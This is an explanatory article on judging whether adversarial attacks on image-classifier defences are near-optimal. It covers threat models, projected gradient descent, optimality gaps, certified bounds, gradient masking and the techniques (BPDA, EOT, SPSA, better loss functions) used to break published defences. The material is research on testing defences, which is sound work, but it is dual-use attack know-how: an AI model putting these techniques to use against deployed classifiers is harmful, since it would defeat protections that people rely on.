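# How to judge whether an attack on a machine-learning defence is near-optimal

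## What it means for an attack to be the strongest possible

Adversarial machine learning is the study of systems that learn from data and of attackers who try to make them fail. Most of its theory concerns classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, and return one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, to make the classifier return a wrong label. A defence is a change to the model, its training or the software around it that is meant to prevent this.

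The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted its pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon. People can't see the difference. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces the clean panda, the perturbation and the altered panda.

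Researchers test a defence by running attacks like this one on a set of test inputs and counting how many the model still labels correctly. A high count may mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the usual evaluation tools cannot show which is the case. To find out, we need to know how far the attack fell short of the strongest possible attack, which is defined only once we specify what the attacker may do.

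### The threat model

Whether an attack is the strongest possible depends on the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attack may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). In an attack on a malware detector, the only mistake that matters is labelling a malicious program as harmless.

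For images, the capability is usually a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the threat model allows under a chosen distance. Under the ℓ∞ distance, ε limits how much any single pixel may change. Under ℓ2, it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and under ℓ0, the number of pixels that change.

A white-box attacker knows the model and all its parameters. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge but may be able to query the model and read its answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker fully knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn anew for each input, but not the design. An attacker who knows the design can build an adaptive attack, one designed for that particular defence. Existing attacks with default settings are a poor substitute because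 their designers tuned them on older defences.

### Two optimisation problems

Write $x$ for the original input, $y$ for its true label, $f$ for the model and $D$ for the distance. An attack looks for an altered input $x'$, and it can do so by solving either of two problems. In the fixed-budget problem, the attacker accepts the budget and does as much damage as possible within it:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x, x') \le \varepsilon .$$

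Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. It stands in for success itself, which is a yes-or-no outcome and gives a search no slope to climb. In the minimum-distortion problem, the attacker insists on an error and looks for the smallest change that causes one:

$$\min_{x'} \; D(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ne y .$$

The answer to this problem is the minimum distortion, written $d^*(x)$, which is set to zero for inputs that the model already gets wrong. The model classifies $x$ correctly under every change of size ε or less exactly when $d^*(x) > \varepsilon$. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs for which this holds, so solving the minimum-distortion problem on every test input gives the robust accuracy at every budget. Conversely, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed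 Integer Programming* that a program that can decide whether any change within a given budget fools the model can find the minimum distortion by binary search.

For very simple models, one can solve the fixed-budget problem by hand. Take a classifier that multiplies three pixel values by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, adds the results, and decides by the sign of the sum. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the best attack moves each pixel by the full 0.1 in the direction that pushes the sum toward the wrong class. This shifts the sum by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, the most the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same rule to logistic regression, which is also linear, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Because the rule is exact for this model, no attack in the same threat model does more damage on any image.

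A deep network is not linear, so the most damaging direction changes as the input moves, and the one-step rule only approximates the strongest attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that the rule's inventors designed it for speed, not optimality.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual remedy is to take many small steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack for the fixed-budget problem. With an ℓ∞ budget, PGD works as follows.

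1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, this gives the rate at which the loss rises as the pixel's value goes up.
3. Add a small step α to every pixel whose gradient is positive and subtract α from every pixel whose gradient is negative.
4. Project back onto the allowed set: if a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, or out of the valid brightness range, return it to the nearest permitted value.
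5. Repeat from step 2, perhaps a thousand times. Then start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are $x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big)$, where $\Pi$ is the projection.

PGD climbs to a local maximum of the loss, where any small step lowers the loss, but there may be a higher maximum elsewhere in the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues searched for one by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima. They also said that isolated higher maxima could still exist. Tjeng and colleagues showed that PGD can miss stronger attacks. On one network for handwritten digits, they computed the exact error rate under attack as 48.98%, where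 PGD had reached 39.22%.

Attacks for the minimum-distortion problem also use gradients. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes Carlini and Wagner's attack as maximising the loss minus λ times the size of the change, with a binary search over λ to find the smallest change that still fools the model.

### The optimality gap

How far an attack falls short has a definition for each problem. For a fixed budget, the optimality gap is the robust accuracy under the attack minus the true robust accuracy:

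$$\text{gap}(\varepsilon) = A_{\text{attack}}(\varepsilon) - A^*(\varepsilon).$$

This gap is never negative. Each adversarial example an attack finds proves that the model fails on that input, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such example exists. The attack's result is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the gap is the share of test inputs on which a fooling change exists but the attack missed it. Even results from AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, are only upper bounds, since someone may yet discover a stronger attack, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes.

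For minimum distortion, the gap on an input is the distortion found divided by the minimum distortion, minus one:

$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{d_{\text{attack}}(x)}{d^*(x)} - 1 .$$

Suppose the smallest change that fools the model has size 0.020 and an attack finds one of size 0.024, a gap of 20%. At a budget of 0.031 the gap doesn't matter, because both changes fit within the budget and the input counts as broken either way. At a budget of 0.022 the attack's change is too large, so the result counts as a miss. An attack can be optimal at one budget and not at another, so anyone who claims an attack is near-optimal has to say which gap they mean and how large a gap they tolerate.

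Both definitions contain a quantity that is usually unknown. Computing $A^*$ or $d^*$ exactly on a neural network is NP-hard, so in practice the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### Optimal under which conditions, and on what

The strongest possible attack depends on the threat model. Suppose a defence is claimed to be robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. Carlini and colleagues do not count an attack that exceeds this limit as a break, even if it stays within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, though it may still be informative. The strongest attack also depends on the attacker's goal. The best untargeted attack is at least as strong as the best attack aimed at any single class, because an input misclassified as the target class also counts as a success for an untargeted attack.

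For a fixed model, the attacker's knowledge of its parameters affects how hard it is to find inputs that fool it, but not which inputs do. Computing power likewise limits only the search. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts computational effort among an attacker's capabilities, and *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) gives every attack the same maximum number of queries, meaning forward or backward passes through the model. An attack can be the best possible with 1,000 queries and still fall well short of the best possible with no limit. A compute budget also makes sense only for a procedure that must work on new inputs, because for one fixed image a program could simply print an adversarial example that somebody else had found after a long search.

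An attack can be optimal on a single input, meaning that it finds the smallest change that fools the model or, at a fixed budget, finds a fooling change whenever one exists. It can also be near-optimal on average over a test set, even if it is far from optimal on a few inputs. The most ambitious claim is that an attack procedure is near-optimal across defences, including ones its designers never saw.

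An attack's success on one model is weak evidence that it is the strongest possible attack on others. Scionis and colleagues scored AutoAttack on a scale where 100% means it matched the best result from their pool of attacks at every budget. Under ℓ2, it scored 99.99% on one model and 93.67% on another. Even a score of 100% would not show that an attack is optimal, because every attack in the pool may have missed a better result. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences and report that no single strategy would have sufficed for all of them.

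### Certificates and the rule of two bounds

To certify that an attack is near-optimal one needs a limit on what every other attack could do, including attacks that nobody has thought of. More attacks cannot supply it, because they all bound robust accuracy from the same side. The limit has to come from a proof. A verifier is a program that proves, for a given input, that no allowed change fools the model, and such a proof holds, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, without relying on the success or failure of any particular attack. The share of test inputs with a proof is the certified accuracy, $C$. The true robust accuracy lies between the two results:

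$$C \;\le\; A^* \;\le\; A_{\text{attack}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{gap} \;\le\; A_{\text{attack}} - C .$$

Papers on training often state the same rule in terms of loss, where the upper and lower bounds swap. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses an attack to bound the worst-case loss from below and a proof to bound it from above.

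Suppose an attack leaves a model with 60% accuracy and a verifier guarantees 55%. No attack can push accuracy below 55%, so this one is within 5 points of the best possible. It may be closer, or even optimal, if the verifier failed to certify some inputs that are in fact safe. If the verifier guarantees only 10%, the attack could be anywhere from zero to 50 points from the best, so we know almost nothing about its strength. The wide range isn't evidence that the attack is weak, because it may result only from a loose proof.

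In practice, the gap between the accuracy an attack leaves and the accuracy a verifier can prove may be small or large. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and allowed changes of 2/255 per pixel. Their attack combined PGD with the verifier's own search for counterexamples. For a network trained with SABR, a method that makes networks easier to verify, the attack left 65.56% accuracy and the verifier proved 63.61%, so the attack was at most 1.95 points from optimal. For a network trained on PGD examples, the attack left 72.41% and the verifier proved about 0%. The verifier had certified none of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds each, so the zero reflects how long proofs take and is little evidence of how robust the network is.

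The same rule applies to distortion. If an attack finds a fooling change of size 0.06 and a proof rules out any below 0.05, the attack's change is at most 20% larger than the minimum for that input. Loose proofs are a problem here too. On small digit classifiers under ℓ∞, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best bound from fast, approximate verifiers was less than half the true minimum distortion. Such a bound could not show that even a perfect attack had come within a factor of two of the minimum.

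A certificate holds only if both numbers are for the same model, inputs and threat model, and someone has checked that the adversarial examples stay within the budget. It also covers only the attack's result on that model. The bounds are tightest on networks trained to be easy to verify, and a PGD attack that comes within two points of the optimum on such a network may do much worse on a defence that interferes with its gradients.

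## Why a failed attack does not show that a defence is robust

A paper that proposes a defence usually lists attacks that failed against it and concludes that the defence is robust. Written out, the argument is this:

1. The attack found no allowed change that fools the model.
2. If such a change existed, the attack would have found it.
3. So no such change exists, and the defence is robust.

The inference from a failed attack to a robust defence is valid, but it assumes that the attack would have succeeded if success had been possible. Running the attack again can confirm that it fails, but it cannot confirm this assumption, because weak attacks also fail when success is possible. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) recommends that evaluators ask whether the attack would find inputs that fool the model if such inputs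 existed.

Often the only evidence that an attack is strong is that it worked before. Tramèr and colleagues found that authors commonly reuse an attack that broke an earlier defence and don't adapt it to the new one. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) uses rot-13, a toy cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, to show why this proves little. The attack moves the letters back 13 places. A designer who switches to 14 places defeats every known attack, but the cipher is as weak as before. Tramèr and colleagues generalise this in an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is not robust. In 2018 Carlini put the number of defence papers at over 200, and well over half of them already had defences that worked against an attacker limited to existing methods.

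Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way through a defence, while a defender must show that there is none. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A gap in a proof doesn't make the theorem false, but it removes the reason to believe it. They argue that critics should likewise be able to reject a defence's evaluation by showing that the attack was too weak, without having to produce adversarial examples themselves.

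### Ordinary reasons for failure

An attack may fail because it stops too soon. "Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense" tested its defence, which randomly switches off parts of the network, with a single step along the gradient. Carlini suggests 1,000 steps as a safe starting point, since no reasonable threat model gives an attacker time for 100 steps but not for 1,000. Extra steps don't help an attack that has settled on a local maximum of its loss, so he also suggests at least ten random starting points.

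An attack can also fail because it was optimised, however well, against the wrong model. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against one model and tries them on another. Uesato and colleagues studied a defence that had won a competition at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The defence uses a network to remove noise from each image before passing it to the classifier. Its designers had tested it with adversarial examples built against the classifier alone. In a replication on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the defended model kept 75% accuracy under this attack when each pixel could change by up to 2/255. But the noise remover and the classifier together form one longer network with usable gradients. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the whole network, accuracy fell to 0%.

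Small details of the code can also weaken an attack. One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined came with its own version of PGD, which left out the sign operation and stepped along the raw gradient. When a classifier is very confident, the gradient of the usual loss can have a length of 0.00001 or less, so each step barely changes the input. This attack succeeded 8.5% of the time at a budget of 0.1, while the same procedure with a different loss succeeded more than 32% of the time. The omission was reportedly deliberate, so it was not strictly a bug, but the low success rate still came from the attack.

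### Gradient masking

The best-studied reason attacks fail is gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attack without removing the inputs that fool the model. Athalye and colleagues found three forms of masking that result from how a defence is built, which they called *obfuscated gradients*.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because some operation in the defence jumps instead of changing smoothly, or because of numerical errors. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show PGD which way to change the pixel. But raising it to 0.71 flips a digit, and enough flipped digits can change the label.

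*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that make random choices each time they run. The attacker computes a gradient for one set of choices, and the model then classifies the image with another.

*Vanishing and exploding gradients* occur in defences that run a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. The gradient through the whole chain is a product of many factors. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to less than a quadrillionth, while factors above 1 make the product grow exponentially.

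Athalye and colleagues examined how common obfuscated gradients were among defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). By their count, nine of the thirteen accepted defence papers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The team's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

| Defence | What it does | Source of masking | Accuracy under the new attacks |
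|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns pixel values into rows of digits | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | Shattered, partly random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs that lie unusually far from their neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly switches off parts of the network | Stochastic | 0% |
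| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward more probable ones | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the nearest output of an image generator | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on adversarial examples | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds adversarial examples made on an earlier model | None found | 15% |

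The datasets and budgets differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. "Completely" also slightly overstates the result for the two defences that kept 5% and 9%, and the one that kept 5% was proposed as a way to detect adversarial examples, not as a defence. Where a paper combined its idea with adversarial training, the figure is for the idea alone.

### Two remedies

For operations with no useful gradient, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose the defence first processes the image with a function $g$, such as JPEG compression, and then classifies the result with an ordinary network $f$. The attacker needs the gradient of $f(g(x))$ and cannot get it through $g$. But compression leaves the image nearly unchanged, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can treat the slope of $g$ as 1:

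$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = g(x)} .$$

At each step, the attack runs the real defence to find the classifier's input, computes the classifier's gradient at that input, and applies it to the original image as if $g$ were not there. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. Using the real $g$ in the forward pass is essential. When Athalye and colleagues also used the approximation in the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker or failed entirely.

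If $g$ changes the image too much for this, BPDA can use a smooth approximation of $g$ instead. For thermometer encoding, the approximation replaced each jump with a ramp. The attack in the paper that proposed the encoding left 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, while BPDA left 0%. With adversarial training added, accuracy fell from a claimed 80% to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The model had been trained against the weaker attack and had not learned to resist the stronger one.

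For randomness, the remedy is to attack the average. If the defence applies a random transformation $t$ to each image, the attacker draws $k$ transformations at every step and averages the gradients:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)) .$$

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) finds a change to the input that works for most of the defence's random choices. Ten random draws per step were enough to reduce accuracy under stochastic activation pruning to 0%. Against random resizing and padding, the original authors' strongest attack had left 32.8% accuracy. EOT reduced it to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the model misclassified it all ten times.

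"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" showed that some images produced by Defense-GAN's own generator fool the classifier. A version of the defence that always found the nearest generated image would leave these images unchanged and fail. The real defence searches imperfectly and sometimes replaces such an image with one that the classifier labels correctly. An attack using BPDA succeeded 45% of the time. Its failure on the other 55% does not prove that Defense-GAN protects those images, because a better attack might succeed on them.

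### Obscurity and attacks without gradients

Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time by another route. They call the average loss under the worst allowed changes the *adversarial risk* $L$, and the average loss under the changes that a particular attack $a$ finds the surrogate risk $\hat L(a)$. The model's *obscurity* to that attack is the difference:

$$\text{Obscurity}(a) = L - \hat L(a).$$

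If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, risk is one minus accuracy, and obscurity equals the optimality gap at a fixed budget. "Optimality gap" describes a shortcoming of the attack, while "obscurity" describes a property of the model that makes its weak points hard to find. Obscurity is usually unknown, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. If one attack leaves 75% accuracy and another leaves 10%, the model's obscurity to the weaker attack is at least 65 percentage points.

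To find such limits they used an attack called SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, which needs no gradients from the model. It picks a random direction $v$ in which every pixel goes up or down by the same amount, and compares the model's output a short distance δ along that direction with its output the same distance the other way. If $J$ is the quantity the attack wants to reduce, the margin by which the true class leads, the estimate of its gradient is

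$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{J(x+\delta v_i) - J(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i .$$

The attack takes a step in the direction opposite to $\hat g$, then projects back onto the allowed set, as PGD does. Because δ is finite, the comparison can span the flat regions and jumps that make the true gradient zero.

SPSA lowered accuracy behind JPEG compression on ImageNet from 15% to 0%. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, it lowered PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to 10%, close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached with BPDA. The attack on PixelDefend took a lot of computation, and Uesato and colleagues warn that a longer search might have found more adversarial examples. They broke the other defences with gradient-based attacks once they chose the right objective. For random resizing and padding, averaging over the randomness lowered accuracy from 36% to 1% or less.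 A detector proposed with PixelDefend, which flags improbable images, caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples while wrongly flagging 1% of clean images. It caught none when the attack also optimised the images to look probable.

Adversarial training held up, with 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. Only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not SPSA. Uesato and colleagues take this as support for the view that PGD is near-optimal on ordinary differentiable classifiers, though they call it "far from conclusive". Because the two attacks use very different methods, their failure on nearly the same images is better evidence than either failure alone. However, Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that gradient-free attacks do poorly against randomised models, where the noise can swamp the differences they measure.

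### The same failures since 2018

Researchers have known about gradient masking for years, but it still occurs. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports unintended gradient masking in classifiers trained on voting data. The trained models' output probabilities were often so close to 1 and 0 that the computer rounded them to exactly those values. This made the gradient zero, so the models looked far more robust than they were. A modified loss avoided the problem.

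DiffPure is a harder case. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean an image over dozens of steps before classifying it. Computing the full gradient through all these steps takes a lot of memory, so its designers used an approximation called the adjoint method. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned that choice because the method is only as accurate as its numerical solver. Two improved attacks followed, but *ADBM* (2024) still judged the evaluations insufficient, in part because one of the attacks did not compute the full gradient. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed the exact gradient, which took more time but less memory, and averaged over the defence's randomness. DiffPure and a similar defence did worse than their designers had claimed. *Auto-ART*, a 2026 literature review,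 still lists incorrect gradients through diffusion models as a current problem and finds no single procedure that deals with gradient masking in every setting.

A coding error made the defence Sabre look robust. Sabre, which filters an image before classifying it, appeared at a leading security conference in 2024. The paper claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. The filter had usable gradients, but the evaluation code wrapped it in BPDA, so the attack followed a poor approximation of them instead. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) changed one line to remove the wrapper, and accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

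The authors released three revised versions of Sabre, and Carlini broke each of them on CIFAR-10. The first revision rounded pixel values with a function whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. He broke it by adding BPDA, which had been the bug in the previous version. The second used plain rounding, which made the gradient zero, so he left the rounding out while searching for adversarial examples. In the third, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, so he reversed the direction of its steps and accuracy dropped to 4%.

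Similar problems affect privacy research. Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct training data from a trained model. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that simple adaptive changes let these attacks recover substantially more than the standard versions did.

Some attacks fail because the defence really is resistant, or at least appears to be after a serious search. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress an image and restore it before classification. The accuracy of one, Hyperprior, collapsed under adaptive attacks, a classic case of masking. Others, which restore the image so that it looks like a natural photograph, lost only a little accuracy. For one of these, CRDR, PGD with the true gradients was the best attack or a close second, which suggests that the gradients were informative and the attack still had little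 effect. At the larger budget of 16/255, an approximate gradient sometimes did better than the true one, so some masking may remain even here.

### How much evidence a failure provides

When a good attack fails, that is some evidence that the defence is robust, though not proof. The strength of this evidence depends on the attack's power, which is the probability that the attack succeeds when the defence can be broken.

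Treat robustness for the moment as a yes-or-no matter. Let $p$ be the probability that the defence is robust before the test, and $w$ the power of the attack. Against a robust defence the attack always fails. Against a breakable one it fails with probability $1-w$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{robust} \mid \text{attack failed}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-w)} .$$

Suppose the prior probability that a defence is robust is 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration. An attack's power is the probability that it breaks a defence that is not robust. If an attack with power 0.9 fails, the probability that the defence is robust rises to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.1), or about 71%. If the power is only 0.3, it rises to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.7), or about 26%, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing. A single failure would raise the probability from 20% to 95% only if the attack had a power of nearly 0.99.

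Random testing is at the bottom of the scale. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so finding none barely changes the 20%.

Several weak attacks that fail can add up to strong evidence of robustness, but only if they fail for different reasons. If ten attacks each have power 0.3 and fail independently, the probability of robustness rises from 20% to about 90%. If all ten are versions of PGD and the same masked gradient stops them all, it rises only to 26%, the same as after one failed attack. Carlini and colleagues warn against padding an evaluation with such similar attacks. The Basic Iterative Method, which is often included, is PGD without the random starting point.

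### Why power is hard to estimate

Nobody knows what value to use for $w$ in the formula. We could estimate it by running the attack on many breakable defences and counting how often it succeeds, but we only learn that a defence is breakable when somebody breaks it. The count therefore omits breakable defences that every attack has failed on, which makes attacks look more powerful than they are. Published breaks have the same effect because, as Tramèr and colleagues note, they typically show the attack that worked and leave out the ones that didn't.

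A success rate on old defences may not carry over to a new one, because the new defence's designers have usually read about the existing attacks and may have chosen their design precisely because those attacks failed against it. The results from ICLR 2018 give a rough idea of how unreliable the usual evaluation was. All nine papers claimed high robustness to adaptive white-box attacks, and seven turned out to rely on masking. Even after the designers' own tests, a reader should have given one of these defences at most about a two-in-nine chance of being as robust as claimed. Nine papers from one conference are a small sample, and evaluations have improved since, but nearly all of the thirteen later defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also been tested against adaptive attacks.

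Evaluators can partly judge an attack's power. Uesato and colleagues argue that obscurity is easier to judge in advance than robustness. An evaluator can check whether the attack optimises against the model actually in use, and whether anything in that model would stop gradients from working. Before attacking several defences, they suspected high obscurity on these grounds, and they were right each time. Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack directly by planting an adversarial example in a modified copy of the model. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen defences failed this test.

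Tramèr and colleagues had to judge whether one of their own attacks was near-optimal. The defence, an ensemble of detectors trained on adversarial examples, had impressed them, and they expected it to survive. Their attack cut its accuracy from 55% to 37% in one version and from 30% to 11% in another, but then made little further progress. They thought it unlikely that anyone could go much lower, because the defence was simple and had no obvious source of masking, the attack was simple enough to leave little room for mistakes, and doubling the steps and adding ten restarts gained only one more point. They acknowledge that this does not prove 37% is the true figure, but it gives a reason to think the attack would have lowered accuracy further if that were possible, which a list of failed attacks alone does not.

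### Stopping early

The people who build a defence are usually the first to test it. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that the easiest person to fool is yourself. A failed attack looks like good news to people who have spent months on a defence, but they have to try as hard as they can to break it. Carlini and colleagues add that attacks often fail because of fixable errors that are very hard to notice.

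Incentives make this worse, even for honest researchers. If an attack breaks their defence, they have no paper and go back to change the defence, but if it fails, they can write up the result they wanted. They therefore soon investigate a bug that makes the attack too strong, but may never look for one that makes it too weak.

Two of the ICLR papers correctly identified an obstacle that would make one kind of attack fail, but took it as a reason to believe in the defence. The random resizing and padding paper considered an attack over many more random choices and dismissed it as "computationally impossible", but EOT does essentially that, with a few samples at a time. PixelDefend ruled out an attack on the whole defence because of vanishing gradients and the computation they required, and both BPDA and SPSA later got past the problem. Sabre's developers went further and told Carlini that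 they had never meant it to withstand future attacks, only the ones in their paper.

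## Choosing what the attack optimises

An attack can have accurate gradients, thousands of steps and many restarts and still fail because it maximises the wrong function. The function it maximises, such as the loss in PGD, is a surrogate objective, a smooth stand-in for success that should increase as the input gets closer to fooling the model.

A good surrogate objective gives successful inputs higher values than failed ones. Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent objective, even an optimiser that always finds the maximum may return an input that fails. The surrogate must also have a usable gradient and cover every part of the defence that could stop the attack.

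### Three objectives for classifiers

The last layer of a classifier gives each class $i$ a score $z_i$, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The most common surrogate is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j} .$$

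The logit margin compares the true class with its strongest rival:

$$M = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y .$$

Apart from ties, the margin is positive exactly when the model errs. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed dividing it by the spread between the largest and third-largest logits, $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$. They call the result the difference-of-logits ratio:

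$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}} .$$

Suppose an attack on a three-class model has to choose between two altered inputs. The logits below list the true class first.

| Logits | Label | Cross-entropy | Margin | Logits ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 1.9, 1.9) | Correct | 1.03 | −0.1 | −1 |
| (2.0, 2.1, −5) | Wrong | 0.74 | 0.1 | 0.014 |

Cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability. For the first input, this is 36% and the other two classes have 32% each, so the model still classifies it correctly. For the second input, the true class has 47% but another class has 52%, so the model misclassifies it. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would keep the first input and discard the second, even though only the second succeeds. The margin and the logits ratio both rank the two inputs correctly.

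Cross-entropy can mislead in this way only between log 2, about 0.69, and log $K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Below log 2, the true class has a probability above 1/2, so the label must be correct. Above log $K$, the true class has a probability below $1/K$, so the label must be wrong. The upper limit is 1.10 for three classes, and both inputs in the table fall inside that range. For 1,000 classes the limit is 6.91. With two classes the range is empty, and cross-entropy and the margin rank all inputs in the same order.

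### Saturation and scale

Cross-entropy also has a gradient problem. Its gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i .$$

When the model is almost certain of the true class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the terms nearly vanish. A defence can cause this saturation without becoming any more robust. If there are two classes and the true class's logit is 5 higher than the other's, its probability is 99.3%. Multiplying all logits by 100 doesn't change any predicted label, but it increases the difference to 500, and the other class's probability is then too small for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use. The computer rounds it to zero and the gradient disappears, as it did for the classifiers trained on voting data.

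Defensive distillation, an early defence, looked strong partly for this reason. It trains one network with its logits divided by a constant, then trains a second network on the first one's probabilities. Earlier attacks succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary networks but only 0.5% of the time on distilled ones. The attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which use the logit margin, succeeded every time. Tramèr and colleagues note that dividing the distilled network's logits by a large constant is enough to break the defence.

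Croce and Hein found the same weakness in newer defences. On one CIFAR-10 model, the gradient of cross-entropy was zero for almost every pixel, and PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant. In their full evaluation, this model's accuracy was 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack and 41.16% under an attack that used the logits ratio to target nine wrong classes in turn. Another model's accuracy was 89.48% under the first attack and 0.00% under the second.

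The margin doesn't saturate, because it is computed without the softmax. But it scales with the logits, so Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could still mask its gradient. Rescaling the logits doesn't change the logits ratio, because the scale cancels between numerator and denominator. Their experiments on 43 models defended against ℓ∞ changes show how much the choice of objective matters.

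| Average accuracy left by the attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | Logits ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| PGD with automatic step sizes | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered accuracy by more than four points, while the better step rule lowered it by one or two. The margin and ratio objectives performed similarly on average, but on individual models the margin did up to 21 points worse than the ratio and never more than 5 points better. For ℓ2 perturbations, the three objectives hardly differed.

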